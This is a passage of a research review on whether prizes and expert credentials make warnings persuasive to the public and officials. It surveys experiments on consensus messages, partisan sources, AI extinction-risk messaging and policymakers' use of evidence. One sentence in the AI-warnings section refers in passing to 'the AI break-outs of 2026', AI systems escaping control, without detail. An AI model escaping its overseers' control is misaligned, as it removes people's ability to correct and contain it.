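The 1995 prize comes closest to a scientist's warning. It went to the physicist Joseph Rotblat and the Pugwash Conferences, through which scientists had worked for decades to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. Of the eight items in the following year, only the two stories announcing the prize and a letter covered anything beyond governments' own efforts.

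These counts cover only two American magazines, and they cannot show what coverage would have been without the prize. The political scientist Ronald Krebs reached a similar but less negative conclusion. He counted 27 prizes since 1971 that the committee awarded in the hope of future progress. In a passage quoted by Time, he wrote that the prize could hardly have had much effect on coverage of South Africa, the Middle East or Northern Ireland, which already had intense media attention. He accepted that it had some success with neglected causes, notably Burma after Aung San Suu Kyi's prize in 1991. Tedford counted a rise from two stories on Burma to four, which suggests that any such gain in these magazines was small, at least in the first year.

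The attention a Nobel peace prize brings has not reliably led to the changes the committee wanted. Krebs's *The false promise of the Nobel peace prize* (2009) examined nine prizes that aimed at change within a country. According to extracts in American Power's *The Perverse Effects of the Nobel Peace Prize* (2010), he judged that six had the opposite effect and three had none. He argued that a prize can embolden activists and frighten an insecure government into harsher repression. However, the committee tends to choose countries where repression is already severe, and repression may have worsened there anyway. In The Star's *Nobel peace prize draws attention, but rarely drives long-term change* (2025), Krebs said that winners' movements often lack the practical support they need for lasting change.

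Kikuta and Hanayama (2023), in *Does the Nobel Peace Prize Improve Women's Rights?*, came closer to measuring belief. They used an international survey that happened to be under way in several countries when the committee announced its prizes, and compared people interviewed just before an announcement with those interviewed just after. The 2011, 2014 and 2018 prizes went to women's rights activists, and the prizes in other years served as the comparison.

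In the two weeks after a prize to women's rights activists, the share of people with the highest level of trust in women's organisations rose by four percentage points, compared with an average share of 11% across the whole sample. People were judging organisations in general, most of which had won nothing, so they seem to have extended the committee's approval of one activist to a whole movement. The survey could not show how long the extra trust lasted. In separate data on news events, violence against women fell after these prizes but returned to its earlier level within two weeks.

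### From attention to an official's belief

None of these studies measured officials' beliefs about how likely a danger is. The reviewers judged a finance paper, the citation studies measured what scientists chose to read and use, and the Peace Prize survey measured the public's trust in organisations. A laureate's warning can get wide press coverage without reaching the official responsible, and an official who hears it may discount it.

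Suppose officials give a risk a probability of 2%, and those who hear a warning raise their estimate to 5.8%, as in the earlier example. If 20% of officials hear it, the average estimate across all officials is 2.76%. If a prize doubles that audience to 40% but makes the warning no more convincing, the average rises to 3.52%, an increase of 0.76 percentage points.

A randomised study could measure the effect on belief directly. Every official would read the same warning by the same scientist and the same account of her research, but only half of the texts would mention her Nobel Prize. She would have to be someone few officials recognise, since those who recognised her would already know about the prize. The researchers would record whether each official asked for a briefing (attention), what probability they gave to a specific harm by a specific date (belief) and how much of a fixed budget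 they would spend on preventing it (action). They should repeat the questions a month later, in case the effect fades as it did in Hovland and Weiss's study.

Such a study would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 11% to 15%, the size of the effect on trust in women's organisations. Congress has only 535 voting members, so the researchers would have to recruit state legislators, local officials or staff.

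Building on Kikuta and Hanayama's method, researchers could also survey officials weekly each autumn. If a committee honoured a scientist who had warned of a danger, the researchers could compare officials' estimates of that danger before and after the announcement, using their estimates of other dangers as a control. Officials would hear of a real prize in the usual way, but such prizes are rare, and the survey might have to run for years before one was awarded.

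## Experiments on expert warnings and public belief

Legislators are hard to recruit, so researchers have tested expert warnings mostly on members of the public. They usually run survey experiments, randomly giving respondents different information and comparing their answers. Some experiments vary the speaker, and others vary how many experts agree, which newspaper carries the evidence, or which argument people read.

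### The speaker

Hovland and Weiss's readers already had opinions about Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, so anything they associated with the two names could have changed their answers. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, avoided this problem by inventing a news outlet, 24hr Nation. In October 2020 they told some of their 2,497 American respondents that its editors had won an award for independent journalism. Others read that it had won the "Ignoble Press Award", and a control group saw only the outlet's name and logo. In the next round, about a week later, the first two groups also read an invented quality report that matched the award they had seen.

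The treatments changed the outlet's reputation. The unflattering version lowered trust in the outlet by 0.55 points on a five-point scale compared with the control group. About six days after respondents last read about the outlet's quality, the effects were still detectable but half as strong.

Respondents also read opinion articles under the outlet's name. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess found some evidence that a better reputation made the articles on gun control and tariffs more persuasive, mainly when they argued for conservative positions. Reputation had no detectable effect on the persuasiveness of an article about subsidising shorter working hours during the pandemic, a policy few Americans had discussed. This surprised the researchers, because psychologists expect people to rely more on a source's reputation when a subject matters little to them. Dangers that nobody has observed are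 often unfamiliar too, so an award may not make a warning about them more persuasive, even when the audience has no settled view.

*Beyond the Facts* (Dioikitopoulos, Megalokonomou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Greece in which young adults received the same message about vaccination from either a medical scientist or a social media influencer. The message raised trust in vaccines and in the health system. Participants rated the scientists as substantially more credible, but the scientists were no more persuasive on average. The scientists' effect depended on how reliable and knowledgeable they seemed, while the influencers' depended on their appeal, reputation and familiarity. A famous laureate may have both sets of advantages. The trial also shows that a speaker's high credibility rating is poor evidence of persuasion.

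Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether the source of a message about AI affects how people respond to it. In their experiment with 2,142 Americans, participants read a text arguing either that AI saves energy or that it uses as much energy as whole countries, attributed to a scientist or a journalist, while a control group read neither text. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable text raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by 20.5 points, and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4.

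The unfavourable text lowered people's view by about as much when it came from a scientist (28.4 points) as when it came from a journalist (30.4). Only one outcome, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, differed clearly between the two, and with so many outcomes, one such difference could easily be chance. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so the experiment compared hearing about research directly with hearing about it second-hand, and did not test text that involved no scientist.

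The unfavourable text also raised support for regulating AI companies, but only by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length. Experiments about climate change have also had weaker effects on support for policies than on belief.

### How many experts agree

A *consensus message* states how many relevant experts agree on a claim. The best-known example is that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), Sander van der Linden and colleagues argued that such a message raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree, which makes them more likely to believe that warming is real, human-caused and worrying. They argued that these beliefs then increase support for public action.

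Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested the 97% message on a much wider population. They recruited 10,527 people online and randomly gave each of them that message, a longer version or a control text. Beforehand, 72% of participants underestimated the scientific consensus.

The table gives the effect of the 97% message in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. The last column converts each effect into the share of readers who would score above the control group's average if answers followed a bell curve. With no effect, the share would be 50%.

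| Outcome | Effect | Readers above the control average |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

Readers learned the fact, but it changed their own beliefs only a little and had no detectable effect on their support for action. The longer version, which added that 88% of scientists consider climate change a crisis, was no more effective. The samples did not represent their countries, since about two-thirds of participants had degrees. Većkalov and colleagues also tested only a single reading, so people who hear the message repeatedly might respond differently.

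Research on vaccines has had similar results. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (2024) found that consensus messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about ten points, but found no evidence that this increased support for vaccination. There is at least one exception. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* describes a large field study in the Czech Republic in which more people got vaccinated against COVID-19 after learning how widely doctors trusted the vaccine. This message may have changed behaviour because people can decide for themselves whether to get vaccinated, whereas climate policy depends on governments.

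An honest consensus message can also weaken belief. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018) tested two figures for agreement among climate scientists. A 97% message raised people's average estimate of agreement from 79% to 92%, while a 63% message lowered it to 67%. Scientists often disagree about speculative risks, so an accurate figure may be lower than the public assumes.

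### Whose experts people believe

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, objected that people don't give every expert the same weight. His theory of *cultural cognition* holds that people's values influence whom they accept as an expert, because believing something their community rejects is uncomfortable. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed about 1,500 Americans descriptions of fictional scientists. Each scientist had a doctorate, a post at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Respondents then read a passage in which the scientist called a risk either high or low.

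On climate change, people with egalitarian values were much readier to accept the scientist as an expert if he warned of high risk, and people who favoured hierarchy and individualism were much readier to do so if he played the risk down. Academy membership did not prevent this. It may have raised his standing with everyone, but the experiment cannot show by how much because every scientist in it was a member. Sources sometimes make their values public, as the journal *Nature* did when it endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020.

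These results have another possible explanation. Someone who already thinks a danger is small has reason to doubt a scientist who calls it large, even without loyalty to a group. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2020), in *The Expert and The Charlatan*, found a similar pattern with advisers who had no names, titles or known values. British participants earned money by choosing between two computerised advisers on 11 economics questions. One adviser gave the answer that academic economists favoured 85% of the time. The other gave the answer that had been most popular with ordinary people in an earlier test, and was right on six questions.

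Most participants chose the adviser who gave the popular answers, which cost them about 40% of what they could have earned. Many kept that adviser even after seeing which answers were correct. People may therefore reject an expert simply for contradicting them, and politics can make this worse.

Kahan also disputed the second step of van der Linden's account. Reanalysing the 2015 data, he found that people who read the consensus message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The 27-country study, which van der Linden co-authored, partly supports both men. It found very small effects on belief and no direct effect on support for action. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement at least as much among right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists as among others. Većkalov and colleagues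 think this is because these groups started with lower estimates and so had more room to raise them.

People can accept that scientists agree and still think the scientists are wrong. To examine this, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, ran an experiment that asked 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed. At each level, participants rated their own belief and the scientists' skill and bias.

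Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on average. That would be a rise of about 12 points from 50% to 99% agreement. As agreement rose, respondents thought the scientists who accepted climate change were both more skilled and more biased. Both conclusions are reasonable, since scientists may agree because they have found the truth or because they share a prejudice. The response was broadly similar across political parties.

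When the imagined agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of people lowered their belief. Near-unanimity may look suspicious, but the average effect implies a rise of only half a point for this step, so many of the falls could be random variation in the answers. Orchinik and colleagues also gave some participants a paragraph on the long history of climate science. It raised belief by a further 2.4 points, so explaining how scientists reached their view seems to have an effect beyond that of reporting how many agree.

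### Evidence in a partisan newspaper

Politicians often learn about research from newspapers, which their voters may consider biased. In *Scientific Evidence and Belief Updating in Polarized Media Environments*, Bertoni, Falco and colleagues (2026) asked 5,014 Italians in May 2025 about the effects of four disputed reforms. Some first read a research finding about each reform, described as reported by a left-leaning paper such as *La Repubblica*, a right-leaning paper such as *Il Giornale*, or unnamed outlets.

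One finding was that migrants who received legal work permits committed half as much crime as those who missed out because the quota was full. Among people who read this, 28.7% believed that legal status reduced crime, compared with 17.5% of those who had not read it, so more than two-thirds of readers still did not accept the finding. Belief rose by eight points on a second reform and five on a third, and did not change significantly on the fourth.

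Whether the newspaper shared the reader's politics made no detectable difference, even though left-wing respondents rated *Il Giornale* 4.7 out of 10 for reliability and right-wing respondents rated it 6.5. The design may have weakened the contrast. In the example that Bertoni and colleagues give, each named newspaper appeared with the words "and other news outlets", and the text always credited the research to Bocconi University, so readers could ignore the newspaper and judge the university.

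The result is compatible with Kahan's, because he varied what the scientist concluded, whereas Bertoni and colleagues varied who reported the conclusion. The Italian reforms had also taken effect, so researchers could measure their impact. A newspaper report of a warning about an unobserved danger cannot include such measurements, so its readers may rely more on their opinion of the person giving the warning.

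### Warnings about AI

Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction from AI distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none.

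The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Participants rated how likely AI was to cause a harm "or be capable of causing" it, so a higher rating does not necessarily mean they thought a catastrophe more probable. On a ten-point scale in the third study, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

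Reading about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction. This effect did not appear in the third and largest study, where respondents also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

This is good evidence that members of the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because a survey respondent can rate every risk eight out of ten, while a committee that spends a day on extinction cannot spend that day on biased hiring software. To test for distraction in legislatures, researchers would have to count hearings and bills.

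The argument from expert opinion performed poorly in an informal poll, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The pollsters asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. The average first answer was 24% and the median 11%. In the main round of 500 people, 65% kept their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it.

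The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates, worse even than a dummy argument that AI might contribute a great deal to music. A reader who commented on the results suggested that this was because the argument cited experts as giving extinction substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", when many respondents had already given a higher figure. An expert estimate of 5% is reassuring to someone who started at 11%.

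AI Impacts did not test this explanation, and each argument reached only about 45 people, so the ranking could be partly due to chance. But the reasoning is sound. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% might alarm a listener who had assumed 1%, while one who had assumed 50% should lower her estimate if she trusts him. Counterarguments also mattered. In an early round that listed them under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them.

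A longer encounter produced a larger shift. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about AI, gave a talk at Harvard on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean rose by six percentage points. The median rose so much partly because people chose from wide ranges, so crossing from one range into the next produced a large change.

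People with little prior knowledge changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. The audience was far from typical, since the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. There was no control group, Soares helped write up the results, and people answered the second survey minutes after hearing him. The event shows that an hour of argument can change an interested audience's estimates, but not how much Soares's standing contributed.

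Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages might mobilise people to demand regulation. Among 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs and children did best, and extinction did worst in every demographic group. They want to build a public campaign, so they measured potential for action rather than belief. A parent may think extinction possible and still be more likely to write to her representative about a chatbot that harmed a child. The test also predates the AI break-outs of 2026, which may have made losing control seem less remote.

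### Honours and lasting effects

None of these experiments varied whether a scientist held an honour. The table shows what participants learned about the source and when the researchers last measured the effect.

| Study | Source | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess | Invented outlet with a press award or a mock award | About six days later |
| Kahan and colleagues | Invented scientists, all in the National Academy | Same session |
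| Dioikitopoulos and colleagues | Medical scientist or influencer | At least six months later |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Scientist or journalist | Same session |
| Većkalov and colleagues | Unnamed climate scientists | Same session |
| Bertoni and colleagues | Left-leaning, right-leaning or unnamed newspapers | Same session |
| AI Impacts | Unnamed experts, in one argument | Same session |
| Kestin and Soares | Soares in person | Same evening |

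The effect of a message seems to last longer than the effect of trust in its source. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that opinion articles moved policy attitudes by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the change lasted at least a month. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the advantage of a trusted source had disappeared within a month. The vaccination message in Greece still had an effect after six months, but scientists were no more persuasive than influencers even at the start.

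### From the public to officials

Officials might respond less than these participants did. In both the Harvard survey and the 27-country test, the people who knew least changed their beliefs most, and a legislator who has attended several hearings on a danger may learn little from another warning. She can also question the speaker and have her staff check the answers, so she needs to rely less on the speaker's title. On a new subject, though, many officials may also be beginners, as most of the local officials in Hatz and colleagues' survey felt they were on AI.

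Party politics may affect officials more than the public. Brack and colleagues found politicians more divided on climate change than voters, so although ordinary Italians responded evenly to evidence, their representatives may not. Unlike a survey respondent, a politician who changes her mind in public may also have to explain it to her party and donors. She might believe a warning and not admit it, and even an anonymous survey may not fully remove that pressure.

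Coppock and colleagues ran one of their two experiments on an elite sample and found lasting effects, which is some evidence that well-placed people also change their minds. But people in an elite sample do not necessarily hold office, and reading an opinion article is very different from deciding how to vote. Experiments with elected officials and civil servants test the question more directly.

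## Experiments with elected officials and civil servants

Few officials answer surveys, so experiments on them are often small, and those who reply are probably more interested in research than those who don't. To study how policymakers change their minds, the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville recruited for almost two years, at events in several countries and in the Washington offices of two development banks, and ended up with 378 people.

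### Officials who changed their minds

In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) gave local and state policymakers across the United States well-established expert findings relevant to policy debates about rent control, genetically engineered crops and HIV among people who inject drugs. Some findings were more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. Lee compared officials who had read a finding with those who had not, and the same officials' answers before and after reading. In both comparisons, beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence, whether or not it suited the official's party.

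In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues found Lee's study "nearly perfectly replicable". This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not show how other officials would respond.

A newer experiment used different officials. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes how Daniel Bergan and colleagues recruited 232 elected local officials, including mayors, councillors and school board members. The officials read about two of four policies. Of the four, conservatives tend to favour stand-your-ground laws and focused deterrence, a crime-reduction strategy, while liberals tend to favour cash assistance and rent control.

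Bergan's team randomly gave each official strong or weak evidence. For cash assistance, the strong version drew on scholarly reviews of American programmes, and the weak version on a local news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it. Conservatives found even the strong evidence on cash assistance less convincing than liberals did, but ideology had little effect on how officials rated the evidence on the two conservative policies.

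Both experiments covered rent control. Bergan's strong evidence raised support for it by more than a point. Lee's officials probably became less supportive, since economists have mostly criticised rent control and one of the studies he cites is about how it misallocates housing. If so, officials followed whichever research the experimenters picked. A lobbyist could exploit this by choosing which studies a legislator sees or which laureates they hear from. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021) similarly warns that many interested groups may try to persuade local politicians with selected evidence.

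A warning should change how probable an official thinks a harm is, but neither experiment measured that. Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, came closer by asking officials for numbers. They first ran a trial with the Illinois State Treasurer's Office, which emailed 7,500 residents about college savings accounts. A quarter of the emails offered no money, and the rest offered $10, $50 or $100 towards a new account. Only four people opened an account. Many states make similar offers, but nobody had tested them in an experiment.

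Briscese and List then asked 143 state officials who work on such programmes to forecast the trial's results, with a chance to win a $25 voucher for coming close. On average, the officials expected that 5% of the 1,875 people offered no money would sign up, or about 94 people, but only one did. Briscese and List showed the true results to a random half of the officials, then asked all of them to forecast a larger trial of 150,000 people.

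Officials who had not seen the first results expected the best incentive to raise sign-ups by 19.5 percentage points on average, while those who had seen them expected about one point. In the larger trial, 21 people opened accounts. Knowing the results also led officials to give more of an imaginary $100,000 to testing a different idea (31%, compared with 21% among the other officials) and less to a larger trial of the same incentives (13%, compared with 19%).

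Officials' general beliefs changed less than their forecasts. Near the end of the survey, they rated how well such incentives work in their own state, and the two groups' answers differed only slightly more than chance would explain. Officials whose own agencies used incentives were much less likely to call them ineffective. They may have seen evidence that the incentives worked, or been defending their programmes.

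Briscese and List also argue that the disappointing result put officials off experiments in general. Officials who had seen it put their chance of joining a meeting about shared research at 60% on average, against 67% for the others, and 4% of them clicked on links to learn more about trials, against 11%. The evidence for this is thin, because neither difference reaches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and only about ten people clicked. The officials who had seen the result had also just given more of their imaginary budget to new trials.

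### Politicians who misread the evidence

Survey experiments by Martin Baekgaard and colleagues and by Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan found that policymakers tended to reject evidence that contradicted their beliefs, and did so more than the general public. *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) cites these experiments.

Baekgaard's team gave 954 Danish politicians figures on the performance of public and private service providers. The politicians were more likely to misread the figures when the correct answer conflicted with their views on privatisation. Giving them more evidence increased the influence of their earlier attitudes on their answers. Christensen and Moynihan asked politicians to justify their evaluations, a step meant to reduce bias, but the politicians relied on their political attitudes even more.

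The different tasks probably explain part of the disagreement with Lee. His officials only had to accept a conclusion that experts had already reached, while the Danish politicians had to work one out from a set of numbers, so their preferences could more easily influence the answer. Lee also chose well-established findings, whereas privatisation divides politicians on principle as well as on results.

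Incentives may also affect how officials respond to evidence. Briscese and List rewarded officials for accurate forecasts in an anonymous survey, and the officials accepted unwelcome news. Politicians who must justify an opinion, as they often must at a televised hearing, may focus on defending it.

Officials can also follow the evidence and still disagree. Suppose one official thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and another thinks it 20% likely, and both read a finding that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to 92% and the second to 43%. Both have moved towards the evidence, as Lee's officials did, but the second still thinks the claim is probably false. It is reasonable for earlier beliefs to have this much influence, but not for officials to misread a table because the answer is unwelcome.

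Vivalt and Coville found that the 378 people they recruited were too ready to accept good news. According to Briscese and List, these policymakers were optimistic about development programmes and changed their beliefs more when results were encouraging. Officials with a similar habit might listen more to a scientist who plays down a danger than to one who warns of it. But a legislator who already wants to regulate an industry may welcome a warning about it, much as a development official welcomes evidence that a programme works.

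### What officials look for in a study

In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos tested which features of a study matter to American local government staff (*What policymakers want*, 2026). They emailed 227,721 employees. Of the 1,713 who replied, only 2.5% held elected office. They showed each person four pairs of imaginary programmes to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, and asked which programmes the person would recommend. They randomly varied 15 features, such as cost, sample size and the method of evaluation.

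Staff were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. They were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme when the evidence came from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group, a difference that could be due to chance. Favourable political conditions made a recommendation 8.9 points more likely than unfavourable ones did.

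Staff also thought the evidence for programmes with large effects was more trustworthy, even though the researchers had assigned the methods at random. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect, which is also how Huber and colleagues explained reviewers' leniency towards Vernon Smith's paper. If officials judge warnings the same way, the size of a predicted catastrophe may sway them more than the strength of the evidence. Nobody has tested this, and some officials may dismiss a prediction of human extinction because it is so extreme.

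The way researchers express a number can also matter. Staff were over ten points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points or standard deviations. Researchers warning of a risk can likewise describe a rise from 2% to 5.8% as a near tripling or as an increase of less than four percentage points.

*Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) reports an experiment with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank in which policymakers chose between programmes. They would accept an estimated effect on enrolment that was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, a difference larger than most programmes' entire effect. They valued an impact evaluation from the same country at a similar 6.4 points.

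An expert's recommendation can therefore change an official's choice even when measurements favour another option. But a local expert knows the schools and budgets involved, which a foreign laureate usually does not. American education officials similarly favoured studies from places like their own in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima 2021). They also preferred larger studies, whereas Spohn's respondents were only 3.2 points more likely to recommend a programme when the sample rose from 20 people to 5,000.

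### Who sends the research

In *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016), 701 policy analysts in four Canadian provincial governments rated the credibility of research summaries on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax policy. To test the effect of a source's name, Doberstein randomly swapped the names of the institutions behind the summaries for many of the analysts. The analysts gave academic research a "credibility bonus" and research from think tanks or advocacy groups a "credibility penalty", regardless of what the summaries contained.

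Doberstein first ran the experiment in British Columbia, then repeated it in three other provinces with similar results. In the first study, analysts also found sources much less credible when they saw them as more ideological. The experiments measured credibility, so they do not show whether the analysts changed their minds about the minimum wage or gave their ministers different advice.

The experiment closest to a test of honours varied the rank of the person giving an opinion. *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) used a short brief summarising research, including evidence on home gardens and on crops bred to be more nutritious. According to the World Bank's *Do policy briefs change beliefs*, one group received the brief alone, and a second received it with an opinion piece by the director of a development organisation. A third received the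 same opinion piece credited to a research fellow, and a fourth received a brief on an unrelated topic.

The brief had little effect on the beliefs of people who already held strong views, but it helped some people without a view to form an accurate one. The version they read made no difference to their beliefs but did affect what they did afterwards, so an eminent name might lead officials to act on a message without making them more likely to believe it. However, a director's title is a sign of seniority, not scientific achievement. The 807 participants were not all government officials, and they came from development agencies' mailing lists, where only about one person in 100 responded.

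García-Hombrados and colleagues ran a much larger test in 5,678 Spanish municipalities. An earlier trial had found that small improvements to a town's Wikipedia page raised overnight stays by 9%. In 2022, the team emailed these findings to mayors and tourism councillors and randomly varied whether they were presented by a left-wing or right-wing think tank, a left-wing or right-wing newspaper, or a professor at the London School of Economics. Over about seven months, the team recorded whether anyone made the recommended changes.

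| Who presented the research | Municipalities whose page gained a recommended edit |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no email) | 2.6% |
| Think tank that shared the local government's politics | 4.2% |
| Newspaper that shared the local government's politics | 4.2% |
| Professor at the London School of Economics | 3.5% |
| Newspaper with opposing politics | 3.0% |
| Think tank with opposing politics | 2.7% |

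Emails from politically friendly institutions raised the rate by about two-thirds, while those from opposing institutions made almost no difference. The professor's result fell in between, but was too uncertain to distinguish from that of the friendly institutions or from sending no email. Every email said that a prominent academic journal had published the research, but this was not enough to make the message effective when it came from an opposing institution.

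Party loyalty had this effect even though improving a Wikipedia page takes few resources and has no obvious political slant. Officials opened the full research about equally often whoever presented it. In a later survey, the team gave 1,600 local officials research showing that a policy expected to do good had done harm. Officials changed their beliefs much more when a friendly or politically neutral institution presented the research than when an opposing one did. The neutral institution was as persuasive as the friendly one. The friendly institutions' lead over the professor in the field trial may therefore reflect officials' willingness to act more than their beliefs, or it may be chance.

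The team had also asked 84 researchers to predict the results, and they greatly overestimated how often an email about good research leads to action. On average, they expected 28% of municipalities to make the changes, which take minutes, after hearing from the professor, and 14% to make them without any email. The actual figures were 3.5% and 2.6%.

### Briefings, colleagues and citations

Personal briefings may do more than emails. Adam Zelizer, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), briefed state legislators on pending bills and found that both they and their officemates became more likely to co-sponsor the bills. Co-sponsorship is public, so the briefings changed more than what legislators said in private. But it is a smaller commitment than a decisive vote, and the trials did not test whether a briefing has more effect when a famous person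 gives it.

In the same programme, Christian Fong reported that when legislators join a new committee in the middle of a term, colleagues who usually work with them begin to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. Legislators seem to take cues from the allies who know most about a subject. A laureate who convinces one respected committee member may therefore influence several votes, including those of legislators who never heard the testimony.

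*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of documents from the US government and think tanks. Democratic-led congressional committees and left-leaning think tanks cited research more often than Republican-led committees and right-leaning think tanks, and the two sides mostly cited different papers.

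This helps explain how officials of both parties can accept the same finding in Lee's survey while their parties still disagree about the facts. Lee showed the evidence to every participant, but in ordinary work aides decide what a legislator reads, and aides on opposite sides may choose different studies. Citations do not show what anyone believed, though, because an aide can add a reference to support a decision the legislator has already made.

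### Risks that nobody has measured

Almost all of these experiments concern policies whose effects researchers can measure. An official can ask how many people a trial included and whether another city got the same result. Those questions have no direct answer for a catastrophe that has not happened. Surveys of officials about AI cover such a danger, but they do not randomly vary who gives the warning.

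If officials rely more on the speaker when direct evidence is missing, an honour would matter more than these experiments suggest. But they might treat a warning based on theory as weak evidence, which barely moved the officials in Bergan's study. That evidence consisted of small studies and anecdotes, so the result is a poor guide to how officials would judge a careful theoretical argument.

None of these experiments gave officials the same warning from a source with and without a scientific honour. Doberstein varied the type of institution, and Beynon and colleagues varied the rank of the person giving an opinion. Most laureates already have a university affiliation, so they would probably get the extra credibility Doberstein found for academics even without mentioning a prize. The prize's own effect could be much smaller than the difference in credibility between a professor and an advocacy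 group.

In a follow-up with the same title as their first study, Briscese and List (2026) plan to test another sign of academic standing. They will show 100 to 300 state officials a savings trial that found no effect. One group will also read why the trial is reliable, including that it appeared in the *Journal of Finance*, a leading journal in its field. Because the same text will describe the trial's design and sample size, the researchers will not be able to tell how much of any difference between the groups is due to the journal's prestige.

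## Loss of trust and party division after scientists take sides

A scientist who warns of a danger may also endorse a candidate, join a march or advise one party's politicians. Critics say this causes a backlash, which can mean three different things. Listeners might come to think the danger less likely than they did before the warning. They might trust the speaker less, or scientists in general. Or supporters of different parties might move further apart in how seriously they take the danger (*partisan polarization*).

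The parties can move apart even while everyone becomes more worried. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both think there is a 2% chance that a danger is real, and a laureate then warns them about it. The Democrat thinks the laureate is three times as likely to warn if the danger is real as if it is not, so her estimate should rise to 5.8%. The Republican knows that the laureate campaigned for a Democrat and thinks he is only one and a half times as likely to warn if the danger is real, so his estimate should rise to 3%. Their estimates are now almost three points apart.

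The warning should lower the Republican's estimate of the risk only if he thinks the laureate is more likely to give it when there is no danger. Few listeners are likely to think that. In recent experiments, people have rarely become less inclined to believe the claim itself, but evidence that they lose trust is much easier to find.

### *Nature* endorses Joe Biden

The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden a few weeks before the 2020 presidential election. In the summer of 2021, Zhang tested how news of the endorsement affected 4,260 American adults (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read that *Nature* had redesigned its website and print edition. Both groups also read that *Nature* was one of the most prestigious journals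 in the world.

The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations, on the 3,885 participants who preferred either Biden or Trump.

| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
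| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Belief that human-caused climate change is real | −0.02 | +0.01 |
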